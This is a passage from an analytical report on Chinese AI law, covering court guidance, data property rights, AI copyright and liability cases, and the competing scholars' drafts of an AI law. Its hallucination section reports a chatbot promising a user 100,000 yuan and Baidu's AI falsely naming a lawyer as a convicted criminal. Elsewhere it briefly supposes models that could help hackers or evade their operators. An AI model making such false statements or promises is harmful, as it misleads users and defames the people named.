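The court chose this form mainly for speed, according to *The Evolving Relationship Between the National People's Congress & the Supreme People's Court* (2026), a post on legal scholar Susan Finder's blog, Supreme People's Court Monitor. Judicial interpretations are meant to last, so the court often drafts them slowly. For the AI guidance, the drafters consulted local courts, government bodies, companies and scholars, but not the general public. The court's judicial committee, a body of senior judges, then approved the text.

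The table shows the Supreme People's Court's main tools. It draws on Supreme People's Court Monitor's *2025 Year-End Supreme People's Court Typical Cases* and the court's annual report to the NPC, *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026).

| Tool | How far it binds judges | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Judicial interpretation | Judges must apply it | 15 in 2025 |
| Policy document | Tells judges how to apply existing law | The September guidance is the first on AI disputes |
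| Guiding case | Binding in practice: judges should refer to its main points in similar cases | 20 in 2025 |
| Reference case | More persuasive than any other case except a guiding case | About 5,300 in the court's database, including guiding cases |
| Typical case | Persuasive, and a signal of current policy | 641 in 2025 |
| Answer on the internal Court Answers Platform | None, though published answers are influential | About 890,000 since 2023 |

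Zhang Jun, the court's president, prefers cases to interpretations and policy documents. Shortly after taking office, Zhang argued that the court can publish a typical case soon after a new problem appears, while the other two take longer to write. Zhang also thought the public would find cases easier to understand. Xi Jinping, China's leader, has likewise said that "one case is better than a dozen documents".

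Deciding case by case suits AI fairly well, because a court can resolve a dispute about a cloned voice without first defining AI or predicting what the next product will do. But a case settles less than a rule does, because the next judge may find that the facts differ. Typical cases also have no authoritative definition or ranking, so a company cannot be sure how much weight a judge will give one.

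The top court selects and edits these cases, sometimes together with a ministry, to promote a policy. Rules can also move from one tool to another. In December 2025, the court issued an interpretation that drew on questions from the Court Answers Platform. Lawmakers also sometimes put rules from guiding cases into statutes. Court cases may therefore supply material for an AI law, much as local regulations do.

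### Three companies and one dataset

Data property rights are harder for the courts because the idea comes from policy and not from a statute. In December 2022 China's leadership issued a policy, known as the "Data Twenty Measures", that avoided the question of who owns data. It separated three rights instead. The National Data Administration's trial guidelines on registration define them as follows, according to a Japanese translation published by the trade agency JETRO:

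- The right to hold data allows a company to keep data it obtained lawfully, or have someone else keep it.
- The right to use data allows a company to process, combine and analyse it, either to improve its business or to make new data from it.
- The right to trade data allows a company to supply it to others, for example by selling it, licensing it or using it as security for a loan.

Suppose a haulage company records its lorries' routes, speeds and delivery times, and has all three rights to those records. It lets a data broker license them to others, and the broker licenses them to an AI developer that wants to train a model to predict delays.

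| Company | May hold the records | May use them | May trade them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haulage company | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data broker | Yes, for the haulage company | No | Yes |
| AI developer | Yes, its licensed copy | Yes, to train its model | No |

The contracts bar the broker from training its own model and the developer from reselling the records. The three rights are most useful in these contracts because they give the companies shared terms for a deal that does not transfer ownership.

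The rights are less useful if a rival steals the records from the broker, because the haulage company has no contract with the rival. The company can register its data, but the April 2026 draft guidelines did not propose a new enforcement right, according to China IP Law Update's *China's National Data Administration Issues Draft Guidelines for Data Property Registration* (2026). A registration certificate would mainly help the company list the data on its balance sheet or borrow against it. To recover its losses, the company would have to sue under unfair competition, trade secret or copyright law.

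Registration is confusing. The intellectual property office, the National Data Administration and the finance ministry each run a separate system, according to a summary on China IPR, a blog on Chinese intellectual property. In unfair competition cases, courts treat the intellectual property office's certificates as preliminary evidence, which the other side can challenge. Demand for clearer rules is growing quickly. *Data as Intellectual Property* (Huang, Fan and Song, 2026) cites an official survey that found the amount of data used to train and run AI grew 42.9% in 2025.

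The drivers also have rights if the records identify them, whatever the three companies agree. A 2024 Beijing Internet Court decision on voices shows how such rights can affect AI. A voice actor had recorded audiobooks for a company that owned the copyright in the recordings. The company let another firm use them to build a synthetic voice, which was later sold in an app. The court held that copyright in the recordings did not include permission to clone the actor's voice, and awarded 250,000 yuan (about US$35,000).

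### Data theft as unfair competition

Courts concluded 908 cases about data ownership and trading in 2025, 25.6% more than the year before. That is very few compared with the 22 million civil and commercial cases they concluded that year, so judges have had limited practice with such disputes.

Chinese courts mostly protect data through the law on unfair competition, which prohibits dishonest conduct by companies and does not require the victim to own the data. In one case from the top court's annual report, a court in Jiangsu ordered punitive damages of 30 million yuan (about US$4.2 million) after the defendant stole a collection of data and built a product with it. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court used the same law to protect the structure and parameters of an AI model that turned users' videos into cartoons, after a rival app copied them.

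The Supreme People's Court issued its first guiding cases on data rights in August 2025. Under one, copying a platform's data without permission and offering the public a substitute for its service is unfair competition. Under another, a company may collect users' data from another platform if the users agree and that platform suffers no undue harm. Together, the two cases give judges a workable test for many disputes between competitors.

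Unfair competition law would help our haulage company against a thief, but it does not determine what happens to the developer's model if the licence ends. The developer can delete its copy of the records, but that does not undo the model's training on them. A judge could interpret the contract but could not create a new kind of property right that binds everyone, because only the legislature may set the basic civil system.

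### Who owns an AI-generated picture

The best-known Chinese ruling on AI and copyright came from the Beijing Internet Court in November 2023. A man surnamed Li had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman. A blogger removed the watermark and used the picture to illustrate a poem. The court held that Li owned the copyright because he had chosen and arranged the prompts, adjusted the settings and selected the result. It ordered the blogger to apologise and pay 500 yuan (about US$70).

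A court in Zhangjiagang, in Jiangsu province, reached the opposite result in a case that became public in 2025. A designer had used another generator, Midjourney, to make pictures of butterfly-shaped chairs, and a company then sold similar chairs. The designer could not produce the original records of how the pictures were developed, and the court rejected the claim because it found no proof of original creative choices. The Beijing Internet Court also rejected a claim in 2025 because the plaintiff lacked such records.

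Although these courts reached different results, they all ask whether a person made original choices. They differ on how much choice is enough and how to prove it. A user who keeps every prompt and draft will have a much better chance in court than one who keeps only the final picture. Disputes over who owns AI-generated works are among the main kinds of AI case the Beijing Internet Court now receives, according to China Daily's *AI-related court cases surge in Beijing* (2025).

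The Supreme People's Court's September guidance does not address whether AI-generated content can have copyright, or whether developers may train models on other people's works without permission. Li Jian told China Youth Daily that opinions on both questions differed widely, so the court left them out. For now, it plans to deal with them through reference cases and the Court Answers Platform, according to People's Court Daily's *技术不是"免责牌"，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026).

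The court did, however, say when developers may train models on personal information. They may generally use information that is already lawfully public, within a reasonable scope, unless the person has clearly refused. They need consent if the training would greatly affect someone's rights. Judges consider how sensitive the information is, whether the model needs it and what use the person could have expected.

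The statutes probably explain the difference. The Personal Information Protection Law already allows companies to process public information within a "reasonable scope", so the court only had to explain what that means for training. The Copyright Law has no clause that applies to training as easily. Judges can adapt an open-ended rule to many new situations, but they have much more difficulty where lawmakers have not decided whether to allow a practice at all.

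### Platforms that generate infringing pictures

Two cases about Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, show how courts divide responsibility for infringing output. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against a company whose website generated pictures of the character on request. The court did not order the company to remove Ultraman from the training data, because the company had used another firm's model. But it ordered the company to prevent ordinary prompts from producing similar pictures, and to pay 10,000 yuan (about US$1,400). It also criticised the company for having no complaints system, no warning about infringement and no labels. The court derived the duty to provide these from the regulators' rules.

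In a Hangzhou case later that year, users of a platform uploaded Ultraman pictures to train small add-on models, which others could use to generate more pictures. The courts held that the users had infringed directly and that the platform had helped them, because it earned money from the service and should have noticed such a famous character. The platform had to pay 30,000 yuan.

The September guidance follows similar reasoning. Judges should consider who supplied the training data, what each party contributed to the output, who profited and what precautions they took. A company cannot escape liability just because an AI made the picture.

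The guidance also helps copyright owners with evidence. An owner must first show that the AI generated the picture and that it closely resembles the owner's work. If the developer denies infringement, it must provide evidence about its training data, its training process and how the model works. Outsiders usually cannot see any of this. Zhao expects companies to need good records of their training data for litigation as well as for regulators.

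### When a chatbot gets it wrong

Chinese courts have reached opposite results on "hallucinations", the false statements that language models invent. Workers' Daily's *"AI幻觉"一本正经地胡编乱造，侵权责任谁担？* (2026) compares the two leading cases.

In the first case, a man surnamed Liang used a chatbot to look up a university for a relative who was applying, and it gave him wrong information. When he challenged it, the chatbot promised him 100,000 yuan if its answer was wrong, and he sued the developer for the money. The Hangzhou Internet Court rejected the claim. It held that a provider must check strictly for illegal and harmful content, but that no law required it to guarantee the accuracy of everything else, which was beyond current technology. The company had also warned users about errors.

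Zhang Jun's report to the NPC in March 2026 described what seems to be the same case and added that the error had caused the plaintiff no actual harm. Zhang said the courts had respected the "margin for error" in innovation (Dang 2026, *China's top court says it treats AI cases with care*).

The other case began in September 2024, when Li Xiaoliang, a lawyer in Nanjing, searched for his own name on Baidu. Baidu's AI answer included a false claim that he had been sentenced to three years in prison, along with a photograph of him in his lawyer's robe. Li complained repeatedly, but the false statements never fully disappeared. He asked for 150,000 yuan for lost work, damages for distress, and an apology on Baidu's home page for eight months.

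Baidu argued that hallucinations were unpredictable and that it only provided a neutral technology. The Nanjing Intermediate People's Court disagreed and ruled that Baidu had a greater duty to check the content because it had gathered, processed and published the information itself. But Li received only a written apology. The courts refused damages because AI was at an early stage and Baidu had taken some remedial steps, according to Legal Daily.

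The two results are compatible because the wrong answer Liang received did him no harm, while Baidu told the public that a named person was a criminal and did not fix the problem after he complained. The Nanjing court's reasoning is harder to reconcile with the September guidance. The court treated Baidu as the publisher of its own content, whereas the guidance borrows the "safe harbour" rule for internet platforms, under which a provider becomes liable if it fails to act after a complaint.

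This would matter to someone who has not complained yet. The provider could be liable from the moment it publishes a serious falsehood under the Nanjing reasoning, but under the safe harbour it might not be liable until the victim notices. Xu Minchuan, a law professor at Southeast University, told Legal Daily that the safe harbour could not protect Baidu because its AI had created new false content. The guidance applies the rule on the basis that AI output is similar enough to ordinary online infringement.

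Xu seems to have the better argument. A forum cannot easily know what millions of users will write, but an AI company designs the system that produces the text. The judicial committee left room for stricter rulings by noting that a provider may also be liable, even without a complaint, if it knew or should have known about an infringement. Judges will have to work out how often that applies to hallucinations.

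People who publish AI text find it harder to avoid liability. In a March 2026 case, the Beijing Internet Court considered a video about a livestreamer's death. The video claimed that the livestreamer's team had pressed for more broadcasts although a doctor had advised rest. Its maker had asked an AI to write the script from online reports and had not checked it. The court ordered an apology and some compensation to the streamer's agency. A court in Hangzhou ordered a blogger to pay 30,000 yuan for an AI-written article that invented a link between two companies.

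Users who repeated false AI statements have paid damages, while Baidu, whose AI generated one, did not. The cases differ in other ways; for example, the Hangzhou blogger was trying to make money. But a large company can probably do more than a blogger to prevent such errors, so the pattern is hard to justify in the long run.

### What judges can do in place of a statute

Sun Haoliang, vice president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, argues in Legal Daily that the September guidance adapts existing law to AI rather than creating a separate set of rules. For example, the guidance treats software and physical products differently. A chatbot provider is normally liable only if it was at fault. For a self-driving car, judges apply product liability and ask whether the car was defective, considering how much it learns on its own and how much control the user has.

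Courts can already provide much of what people want from an AI law. People can sue over a deepfake, a stolen dataset or a defamatory AI answer, and judges now have common criteria for deciding these cases. Courts can also act before a trial ends. For example, a woman who discovers fake sexual images of herself can ask for an injunction ordering both the user and the AI provider to stop the harm.

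Even so, someone has to discover the harm, identify a defendant and bring a case. News of the final Baidu judgment came in June 2026, about twenty months after Li first found the false answer. Many people would not pursue a case that long for an apology. Harm that affects a million people slightly, such as a biased ranking of job applicants, may never reach a judge.

The prospect of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to be careful before release, because judges deciding whether a company was at fault consider what it did to prevent harm and what was technically possible. But the effect depends on how much a careless company stands to lose. A 30 million yuan judgment will discourage data theft, but having to apologize, or to pay 10,000 yuan over an Ultraman picture, gives a company little reason to spend even one engineer's time on prevention.

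Judges also cannot create the institutions that would check AI in advance. They cannot set up a regulator with inspectors, require developers to obtain a licence or order every company to test its models for dangerous abilities. They also cannot introduce no-fault liability for powerful models, because that would need a statute.

These limits matter most for rare but severe accidents. If a model helped criminals shut down a hospital network, the patients could sue afterwards, but compensation would not undo the harm and the developer might not be able to pay it in full. The courts' own newspaper, People's Court Daily, described lawsuits after the event as only one part of the response to AI's risks. After the Baidu case, several scholars, including Zhang Linghan, called for more prevention through filing, testing and regulatory sandboxes.

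The courts have therefore made a comprehensive AI law less urgent for everyday disputes, but not for making sure models are safe before release. Safety rules would also help judges. The Guangzhou court was able to use the generative AI measures to decide how much care the Ultraman website should have taken, but if a model causes a serious accident today, a judge has no comparable rule on which tests its developer should have run.

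## Which areas one law would bring together

A comprehensive AI law could cover more than safety testing. In its plan of 11 May, the State Council promised better legislation in seven areas: data, computing power, algorithms, property rights, cybersecurity, supply-chain security and "key application scenarios", meaning important uses such as driving or medicine. The Chinese wording of "comprehensive legislation" fits a short general law with separate laws around it better than a single statute covering all seven areas.

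### The sentence of 11 May

In the Chinese text, which Legal Daily quotes, a semicolon separates the comprehensive legislation from the legislation on AI's common elements and key uses, and all seven areas come after it. The list of common elements ends with 等, which often means "and so on", so the list may be incomplete.

The State Council will "push forward" (推进) the comprehensive legislation but "improve" (完善) the legislation on the seven areas. The second verb suggests that it expects to build on existing laws there. But Chinese officials also talk of "improving" a field of law when they add a new statute to it, so the wording doesn't rule out new statutes in those areas.

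The Chinese text uses a verb, 规范 (to regulate), where the translation in China IP Law Update has "regulations for key application scenarios". The rules could therefore have any rank, although the English suggests regulations issued by the State Council.

The NDRC divided the work in the same way on 3 November. The table compares the two statements, using Caixin's Chinese report for the NDRC's.

| Part | State Council, 11 May | NDRC, 3 November |
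|---|---|---|
| General legislation | Comprehensive legislation for AI's healthy development | Foundational, comprehensive legislation, as the main frame of a system of AI laws and regulations |
| Common elements | Data, computing power, algorithms, property rights, cybersecurity, supply-chain security | Data, computing power, algorithms |
| Uses | Legislation to regulate key application scenarios | The same |
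| Standards | Not mentioned | Safety standards and ethical guidelines for an AI system's whole life |

The NDRC's Wang Ruomeng introduced the general legislation with "on the one hand" (一方面) and the rest with "on the other hand" (另一方面). This wording separates the two more clearly than a semicolon does, so they are harder to read as a single project. Wang named only three common elements but added 等 ("and so on"), so the shorter list probably doesn't mean that the government had dropped the other three.

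### Data property or intellectual property

The Chinese term for the fourth area is 产权, which means "property rights". English versions narrow it in different ways. China IP Law Update and Raymond Sun's newsletter have "intellectual property rights", while MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) has "data property rights". National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) also has "intellectual property rights", but it reprints the China IP Law Update translation, so it isn't independent support.

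Chinese has exact terms for intellectual property (知识产权) and data property rights (数据产权). The State Council used neither here, although Chinese officials routinely use both. Zhi Zhenfeng used both in the Legal Daily interview, calling for intellectual property rules that suit AI and for clear data property rights.

"Property rights" is therefore the right translation, and the term most likely covers both intellectual property and data property rights. The sentence doesn't limit the term to intellectual property, and "data property rights" alone is a little less likely because data is already a separate item on the list.

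Data and intellectual property also overlap in policy. In July 2026 the State Council approved an intellectual property plan for 2026 to 2030. According to Labour Daily's *AI知识产权保护写入"十五五"规划* (2026), it is the first such national plan to call for better rules on protecting algorithms and AI-generated output. The plan also calls for exploring rules on "data intellectual property".

### One large law or a short one

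Supporters of a broad law can point to the word "comprehensive" and to the gaps left when laws are written separately. Procuratorate Daily argued in October that when each ministry writes law for its own field, risks that cross several fields can end up covered by none of those laws. But the same article reported a preliminary consensus among scholars that China should not expect to pass one all-inclusive law in one step. This is a journalist's summary of academic opinion, not a survey, but it matches what most of the scholars in this debate propose.

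Chinese lawmakers call merging statutes "codification" (编纂). The NPC Standing Committee's plan uses the term for integrating and revising the existing environmental laws, and the NPC passed an Ecological and Environmental Code in March 2026. For AI, the plan refers only to "legislative projects" (立法项目), which could mean one law or several.

The State Council's list of projects is stronger evidence. At least ten of them relate to one of the seven areas. Four are numbered projects: the revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law and regulations on supply-chain security, internet information services and the layout of computer chips. Another six are in preparation, including a telecommunications law, a cybercrime law and revised rules for carrying out the Copyright Law. Most of these would be needed even without AI, and the State Council evidently did not plan to hold them back until an AI law was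 ready.

A short law could still mention all seven areas. Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law already mentions three of them without imposing any duties on companies. Journalists could accurately report that an AI law "covers" data and chips even if it only promised state support for them.

The next table shows how much law each area already has. Its last column also draws on People's Daily's *《2026年数字经济发展工作要点》印发* (2026), which summarises the National Data Administration's tasks for the year.

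| Area | Main rules today | Main agencies | Separate work in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Data Security Law, Personal Information Protection Law | CAC, National Data Administration | National registration of data property; draft opinion on data for AI; work on a Digital Economy Promotion Law |
| Computing power | No statute of its own; mostly plans and investment | NDRC, National Data Administration, industry ministry | National computing network |
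| Algorithms | Departmental rules on recommendation, deep synthesis and generative AI | CAC | Revised measures on internet information services |
| Property rights | Civil Code; copyright, patent and unfair competition laws | Central Propaganda Department (copyright), intellectual property office (patents), National Data Administration (data) | Revised copyright regulations |
| Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity Law | CAC, police, industry ministry | Regulation on classified protection; cybercrime law |
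| Supply chains | General trade and security laws | Several economic ministries | State Council regulation on industrial and supply-chain security |
| Key uses | Laws for each sector, and CAC rules for some services | The ministry for each sector | Revised Road Traffic Safety Law |

### Data

Existing law covers many questions about data and AI. In September 2025, police found that a company selling training data had processed people's facial data without first doing the privacy assessment that the rules require. They penalised the company and ordered it to correct the problem. In April 2026, there was a public outcry over news that a company had turned a former employee into an AI "digital human" and kept it working. The legal scholar Wu Xuan told Procuratorate Daily that a worker's face, voiceprint and distinctive way of speaking are personal information, so the employer needs consent to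 collect them.

Zhi nevertheless thinks that rules on data, algorithms and computing power are where China's law falls furthest short and holds the industry back most. The National Data Administration is trying to fill part of this gap with its draft opinion of 26 November. According to Xinhua, the draft covers data used both to train models and to run them, and would improve the rules on who is liable when data is transferred. The agency also promises to keep adjusting the rules as new kinds of business appear, which is sensible for a fast-moving market. However, an opinion can't override the Copyright Law.

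A general AI law could set one test for when a developer may train on material that is both copyrighted and personal. That test would probably prevail over the older statutes because it would be newer and more specific. The right to see or delete one's personal information should stay in the Personal Information Protection Law, because people need it whether or not a company uses AI.

Data property rights are harder to place. They matter to banks and haulage companies as much as to AI developers, so they might fit better in the Digital Economy Promotion Law. The National Data Administration says it is advancing that law, but neither legislative plan for 2026 lists it. If work on both laws continues, the drafters will have to agree which law defines the rights, or China could end up with two definitions.

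### Computing power

China's policy on computing power is mostly to build more of it. The NDRC's Jiang Yi said in July that the country's computing capacity for AI was 2.8 times its level a year earlier, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal. Jiang also cited an estimate that the national computing network would attract 4 trillion yuan (about US$560 billion) of new direct investment between 2026 and 2030, and warned against a disorderly rush to build.

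The State Council treats the network as infrastructure. National Business Daily's *国务院：审议通过《知识产权保护和运用"十五五"规划》* (2026) reported that at a meeting on 20 July, the council reviewed progress on six networks together, including those for water, electricity and logistics. An AI law would add little to decisions about where to put data centres or how to power them. Officials have to revise these decisions as demand and electricity supply change, which is easier to do in a plan than in a statute.

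A general law could also use computing power to trigger safety duties, for example by requiring developers to notify the regulator before a training run that uses more than a set amount of computation. The amount is easy to measure before anyone knows what the model will be able to do, but it is a rough guide to danger because better methods let developers get the same abilities from less computation. The law should therefore create the duty and let a ministry adjust the threshold.

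### Algorithms

Algorithm regulation is the strongest candidate for inclusion in the general law. The CAC's rules on algorithms are fairly mature, but they overlap, and their low legal rank keeps penalties small. A statute could replace the separate filings with one and extend some duties to algorithms the public never sees, such as those that sort job applicants. The technical tests should stay in rules and standards, which regulators can update every year.

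One law would not cover everything. For example, the article on delivery platforms' algorithms in the road traffic bill depends on traffic law and the police who enforce it, so moving it to an AI law would bring little benefit.

### Property rights

Several bodies share the work on intellectual property. The government's yearly plan for the field, *2026年知识产权强国建设推进计划* (2026), puts the Central Propaganda Department and the Ministry of Justice in charge of revising three copyright regulations. The intellectual property office and the Ministry of Justice are jointly responsible for trademarks and chip layouts.

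An AI law could decide whether developers may train on copyrighted works without permission, a question the Supreme People's Court left open in September. But the Copyright Law allows administrative regulations, as well as laws, to add to its list of permitted uses, so the State Council could probably create an exception for AI training when it revises the law's implementing regulations. This would be quicker than passing a new law, though a decision that moves so much money between publishers and AI companies arguably belongs with the legislature.

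Ma Yide, the NPC deputy who called for more systematic digital legislation, is wary of uniform rules on intellectual property. Ma told National Business Daily in July that stronger protection helps innovation only up to a point, after which it raises costs and slows the spread of knowledge. Ma thinks that point differs between industries and regions. It would be hard to set it for music, software and medical research in one general AI law, so most of the detail should stay in the intellectual property laws.

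### Cybersecurity and supply chains

The Cybersecurity Law protects networks, including those that AI companies run, so these companies don't need a second set of rules on passwords, backups and stolen data. The State Council is also preparing a regulation on classified protection, a system that grades networks by importance and sets stricter duties for the higher grades.

These rules deal less well with models that can attack networks. A developer could secure its own computers perfectly and still release a model that helps criminals break into other people's. A general law could require developers to test for this ability before release and to report serious incidents afterwards. Lawmakers could add the duty to the Cybersecurity Law instead, but they would then need to put the same duty in another law for models that could help create biological weapons. Setting a common rule on dangerous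 abilities is one of the better reasons for a general law.

The May sentence leaves unclear whether "supply-chain security" refers to access to advanced chips or to the software, data and models that developers obtain from others. According to CCTV's report of the May briefing, the Ministry of Justice led the drafting of the State Council's supply-chain regulation, which covers industry in general. Chips should stay under rules of this kind, because a foreign embargo raises much the same problems for a chip as for a medicine or an aircraft part.

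A flaw in an AI model can spread to every product built on it. A hospital's diagnostic system, for example, may use a model that one company developed and another adapted. A general law could require developers in any industry to keep a record of the models and data they build on and to warn their customers about serious flaws, regardless of which industry uses the product.

### Key uses

Separate laws make the most sense for particular uses of AI. A police officer needs to know whom to penalise when a self-driving car runs a red light, and a drug regulator needs evidence that diagnostic software finds tumours. Besides the road traffic bill, the State Council is preparing a regulation on the approval of motor vehicles for production. Carmakers will need the rules in both, and an article on "high-risk systems" in an AI law would not replace either.

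A general law would be most useful for sectors that have no AI rules of their own, such as recruitment or private tutoring. It could set minimum requirements, for instance that a person must be able to override the system and that anyone affected by a decision can ask for a review. Sector laws could then add stricter ones. Without such a minimum, people in these sectors have no protection designed for AI until a ministry notices a problem and writes a rule.

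### What a draft would have to show

A published draft would make it fairly easy to tell a short law from a large one that absorbs existing rules. Its last articles would be a better guide than its title or number of chapters. The final article of the Civil Code, which took effect in 2021, repealed nine older laws by name. An AI law that absorbed the rules on data or cybersecurity would need a similar list, or at least amendments to the statutes concerned. A clause letting other laws prevail where they have their own provisions would suggest a short law.

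The law would change how China governs all seven areas if its articles on regulators put one authority in charge of AI and let it settle disputes between ministries. The wording common in Chinese statutes, which requires each department to act "within the scope of its duties", would leave today's division of work largely unchanged.

A draft would be hardest to classify if it had a chapter on each area and those chapters were full of sentences that begin "the state supports". Readers could then check the chapter on legal liability to see which articles carry a penalty. If a developer can be fined for skipping a safety test but not for anything in the chapters on data and computing power, those chapters are mostly policy, and companies' duties in those areas will still come from the separate laws.

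## Whether the law should first promote AI or control its risks

Most supporters of a comprehensive AI law want it both to help the industry and to limit harm, but they disagree about which aim should prevail when a regulator has to choose. The government has published no text that settles this, so the clearest evidence comes from scholars' draft laws, where each position is written out as legal provisions.

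### Three groups of drafters

A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences that includes Zhou Hui published the first of these drafts, which it calls a "Model Law", in August 2023. About three months earlier, the State Council had announced that it would work towards an AI law, according to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*. The team released version 1.1 in September 2023, 2.0 in April 2024 and 3.0 in 2025. The first version, available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), came out of a research project on China's system for AI ethics review and regulation, which helps explain why so much of it is about control.

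In March 2024, six law academics and Cheng Ying, of the research institute under the industry ministry, wrote a rival text, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). The text, called the professors' draft below, lists Zhang Linghan first among its drafters.

Zhejiang University's law school and three research institutes released the newest proposal, version 1.0, in October 2026. Caixin introduced it with three questions that the drafters want the law to answer: whether a company may train a model on an illustrator's work without permission, how far a provider is responsible for a language model's mistakes, and how the victim of a deepfake video can collect evidence and get redress.

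Experts from 20 academies and universities and one company wrote version 2.0 of the Model Law, and some of them advise the government on AI legislation, according to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024). Scholars have influenced Chinese digital law before, and *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the Personal Information Protection Law as an example. The drafts are therefore worth reading closely, but an adviser's involvement in a proposal doesn't show that officials agree with it.

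### A permit before development

Model Law 1.0 would require a permit for any AI on a "negative list" and only a filing with the regulator for the rest. The permit would cover research and development as well as sale, so a company would need it before starting to build a listed product.

An applicant would have to be a company established in China with a Chinese citizen in charge. It would also need specialist safety staff, an emergency plan and an ethics review system. The regulator would do a preliminary check within 10 working days and normally decide within 45 days. If a technical improvement later changed the risks, the company would have to apply again. That could be a serious burden for a developer that updates its model every few weeks.

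As Wang and colleagues explain it, regulators should concentrate on high-risk activities and require little paperwork from everyone else. They describe the Model Law as centralised and precautionary, and the professors' draft as more flexible and friendlier to innovation. Wang and all four colleagues appear to be among the 30 people credited with version 3.0 of the Model Law, so they are partly describing their own work.

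The Model Law would relax the current rules for many consumer apps, so "precautionary" is a misleading description of how it treats ordinary products. A provider outside the negative list would file within 10 working days after launching a service, whereas the provider of a public chatbot in China must now file before launch. The Model Law would also extend filing to companies that sell AI only to other businesses, which the generative AI measures mostly do not cover.

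The draft leaves the contents of the list to a new National AI Office, which would publish it at least six months before the law took effect. The office would consider how important a kind of AI is to the economy and society, and how much harm would follow if someone attacked, tampered with, stole or misused it. This test works well for software that runs a power grid, but less well for a model that might cause damage without any attacker or misuse, which is the case that worries people who fear losing control of AI.

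Article 43 would place special duties on developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. These developers would have to manage risks to national security and the public, and stop supplying customers who seriously broke the law. They would also have to set up a supervisory body of mainly outsiders and publish a yearly report on their social responsibility. An outside body with access to the laboratory could learn things that don't appear in any filing. But the article doesn't require developers to test whether a model can hack computers, help make weapons or evade its operators.

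Part of the reason is that the Chinese word 安全 means both safety and security. The Model Law's list of basic prohibitions begins with content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. A law could have very strict 安全 rules that focus on chatbots' political output. To see how a future official draft treats catastrophic risk, readers will have to check what each "safety" article requires companies to test.

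The Model Law's penalties are much higher than those in current AI rules. A company that refused to correct a violation would be fined up to 1 million yuan (about US$140,000), or in serious cases up to 50 million yuan or 4% of the previous year's revenue. The 50 million yuan figure is 250 times the highest fine in the measures on human-like interaction. Developing listed AI without a permit could also bring a fine of up to 4% of revenue.

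Version 1.0 was evidently still a prototype. Its penalty for working without a permit cites Article 32, which covers answering the public's questions, instead of Article 24, which requires the permit. The general penalty article starts with violations of Article 34, so read literally, it would not cover Article 33, the duty to test a product before release.

Under the draft, a company whose AI harmed someone would have to pay compensation if it had not met its duties under the law, unless it could prove that it was not at fault. This would make it much easier for someone refused a loan by a secret algorithm to sue, because they would not have to prove the lender's mistake themselves. But companies with a sound compliance system could escape punishment for some violations, and the regulator would list minor offences that it would not penalise.

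### Innovation in the first line

The two drafts differ from their opening sentences onward. The Model Law gives its first purpose as regulating the development, provision and use of AI, and later mentions promoting AI's "safe development". The professors' draft starts with promoting innovation, followed by the "healthy development" of the industry and then regulation. It has 18 articles on promotion, compared with eight in the Model Law.

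Several of those 18 would benefit companies. Firms running key projects would get tax credits, smaller firms would get access to public computing power, and government buyers would prioritize safe and reliable AI products. The state would also encourage insurers to develop cover for AI accidents. Insurance could improve safety too, since an insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to ask how a product was tested.

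The main restrictions in the professors' draft depend on risk classes. According to Wang and colleagues, "critical AI" is AI that significantly affects infrastructure, individual rights or the interests of society. Its developers and providers would have to assess risks and prepare for emergencies. AI in special fields such as health care and driving would have its own rules.

| Question | Model Law 1.0 | Professors' draft |
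|---|---|---|
| First aim in Article 1 | Regulate AI | Promote innovation |
| Scope | Development, provision and use in China, and activities abroad that affect China | The same |
| How it sorts AI | Permits for a negative list, filing for the rest | Extra duties for critical AI and for special fields |
| Regulator | A National AI Office | A main oversight department for AI at different levels of government |
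| Open source | Encourages platforms and communities | Supports projects; lets agreements divide responsibility |
| Copyrighted training data | No exception | Free use without permission, under conditions |
| Individual rights | Explanation of decisions with a large impact | Explanation, refusal and a new decision involving a person |

The last row shows that the draft that puts innovation first gives individuals more power over a company's decisions, contrary to the usual description of the two texts. A job applicant rejected by software could demand a new decision that involves a person, while the Model Law would let the applicant ask for an explanation and complain if it was unreasonable. The labels "promotion" and "control" are therefore too broad to describe a whole draft, because the same draft can set favorable rules for companies that want training data and strict rules for companies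 that automate decisions about people.

Both drafts define AI broadly. The Model Law covers automated systems that work with some autonomy towards particular goals and affect a physical or virtual environment by predicting, recommending or deciding. That includes both spam filters and frontier models, so the law's effects would depend largely on how it sorts AI by risk. The professors' draft separately defines general-purpose AI as AI with "broad cognitive capabilities" and many uses, which at least gives lawmakers a category for the most capable models.

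Both proposed laws also cover AI development, which most current rules do not. Either law would apply to a company that trained a powerful model and used it only internally. This is probably the most important point on which the two groups agree.

### How the Model Law changed

The Academy's team added more support for industry in later versions. Version 2.0 introduced tax benefits for companies that invest in AI safety, an expert ethics committee, and duties for state bodies and platforms. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) kept the negative list and added provisions on open source and intellectual property. Experts quoted in Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024) presented the new version as part of China's effort to promote AI innovation.

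In *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* (2025), Zhou, Cao and colleagues proposed tax incentives and other support for smaller firms, rewards for open-source work, and a safe harbour for generative AI providers. They kept permits for the riskiest AI, added protection for whistleblowers, and proposed requiring regular checks on whether laws still suit the technology.

Protecting whistleblowers is a useful addition, because an engineer may know about a dangerous test result months before any regulator does. It also places almost no burden on honest companies. The tax benefit for safety spending likewise helps both to promote AI and to control its risks, though officials would have to prevent firms from relabelling ordinary engineering as safety work.

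The safe harbour is a more one-sided change. Version 1.0 made a company prove that it was not at fault, which favours the injured person. A stronger safe harbour moves some of the risk back to that person. A reasonable defence of the change is that courts find it hard to establish who caused a false or infringing output, but victims face the same difficulty and know far less than the provider about how the model works.

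### Copyright and open models

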